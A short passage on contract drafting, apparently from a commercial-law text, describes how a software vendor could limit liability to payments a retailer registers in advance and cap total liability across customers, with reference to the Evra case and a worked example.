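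The vendor could offer a narrower clause that covers only payments the retailer registers in advance, with the deadline and the likely loss. The vendor would then know what was at stake, which Swiss Bank did not in *Evra*, and could have someone monitor those payments. It might also cap its total liability for a single incident at $2 million across all customers. If a faulty update gave all 100 customers equal claims, the retailer would receive $20,000 towards its $400,000 loss.
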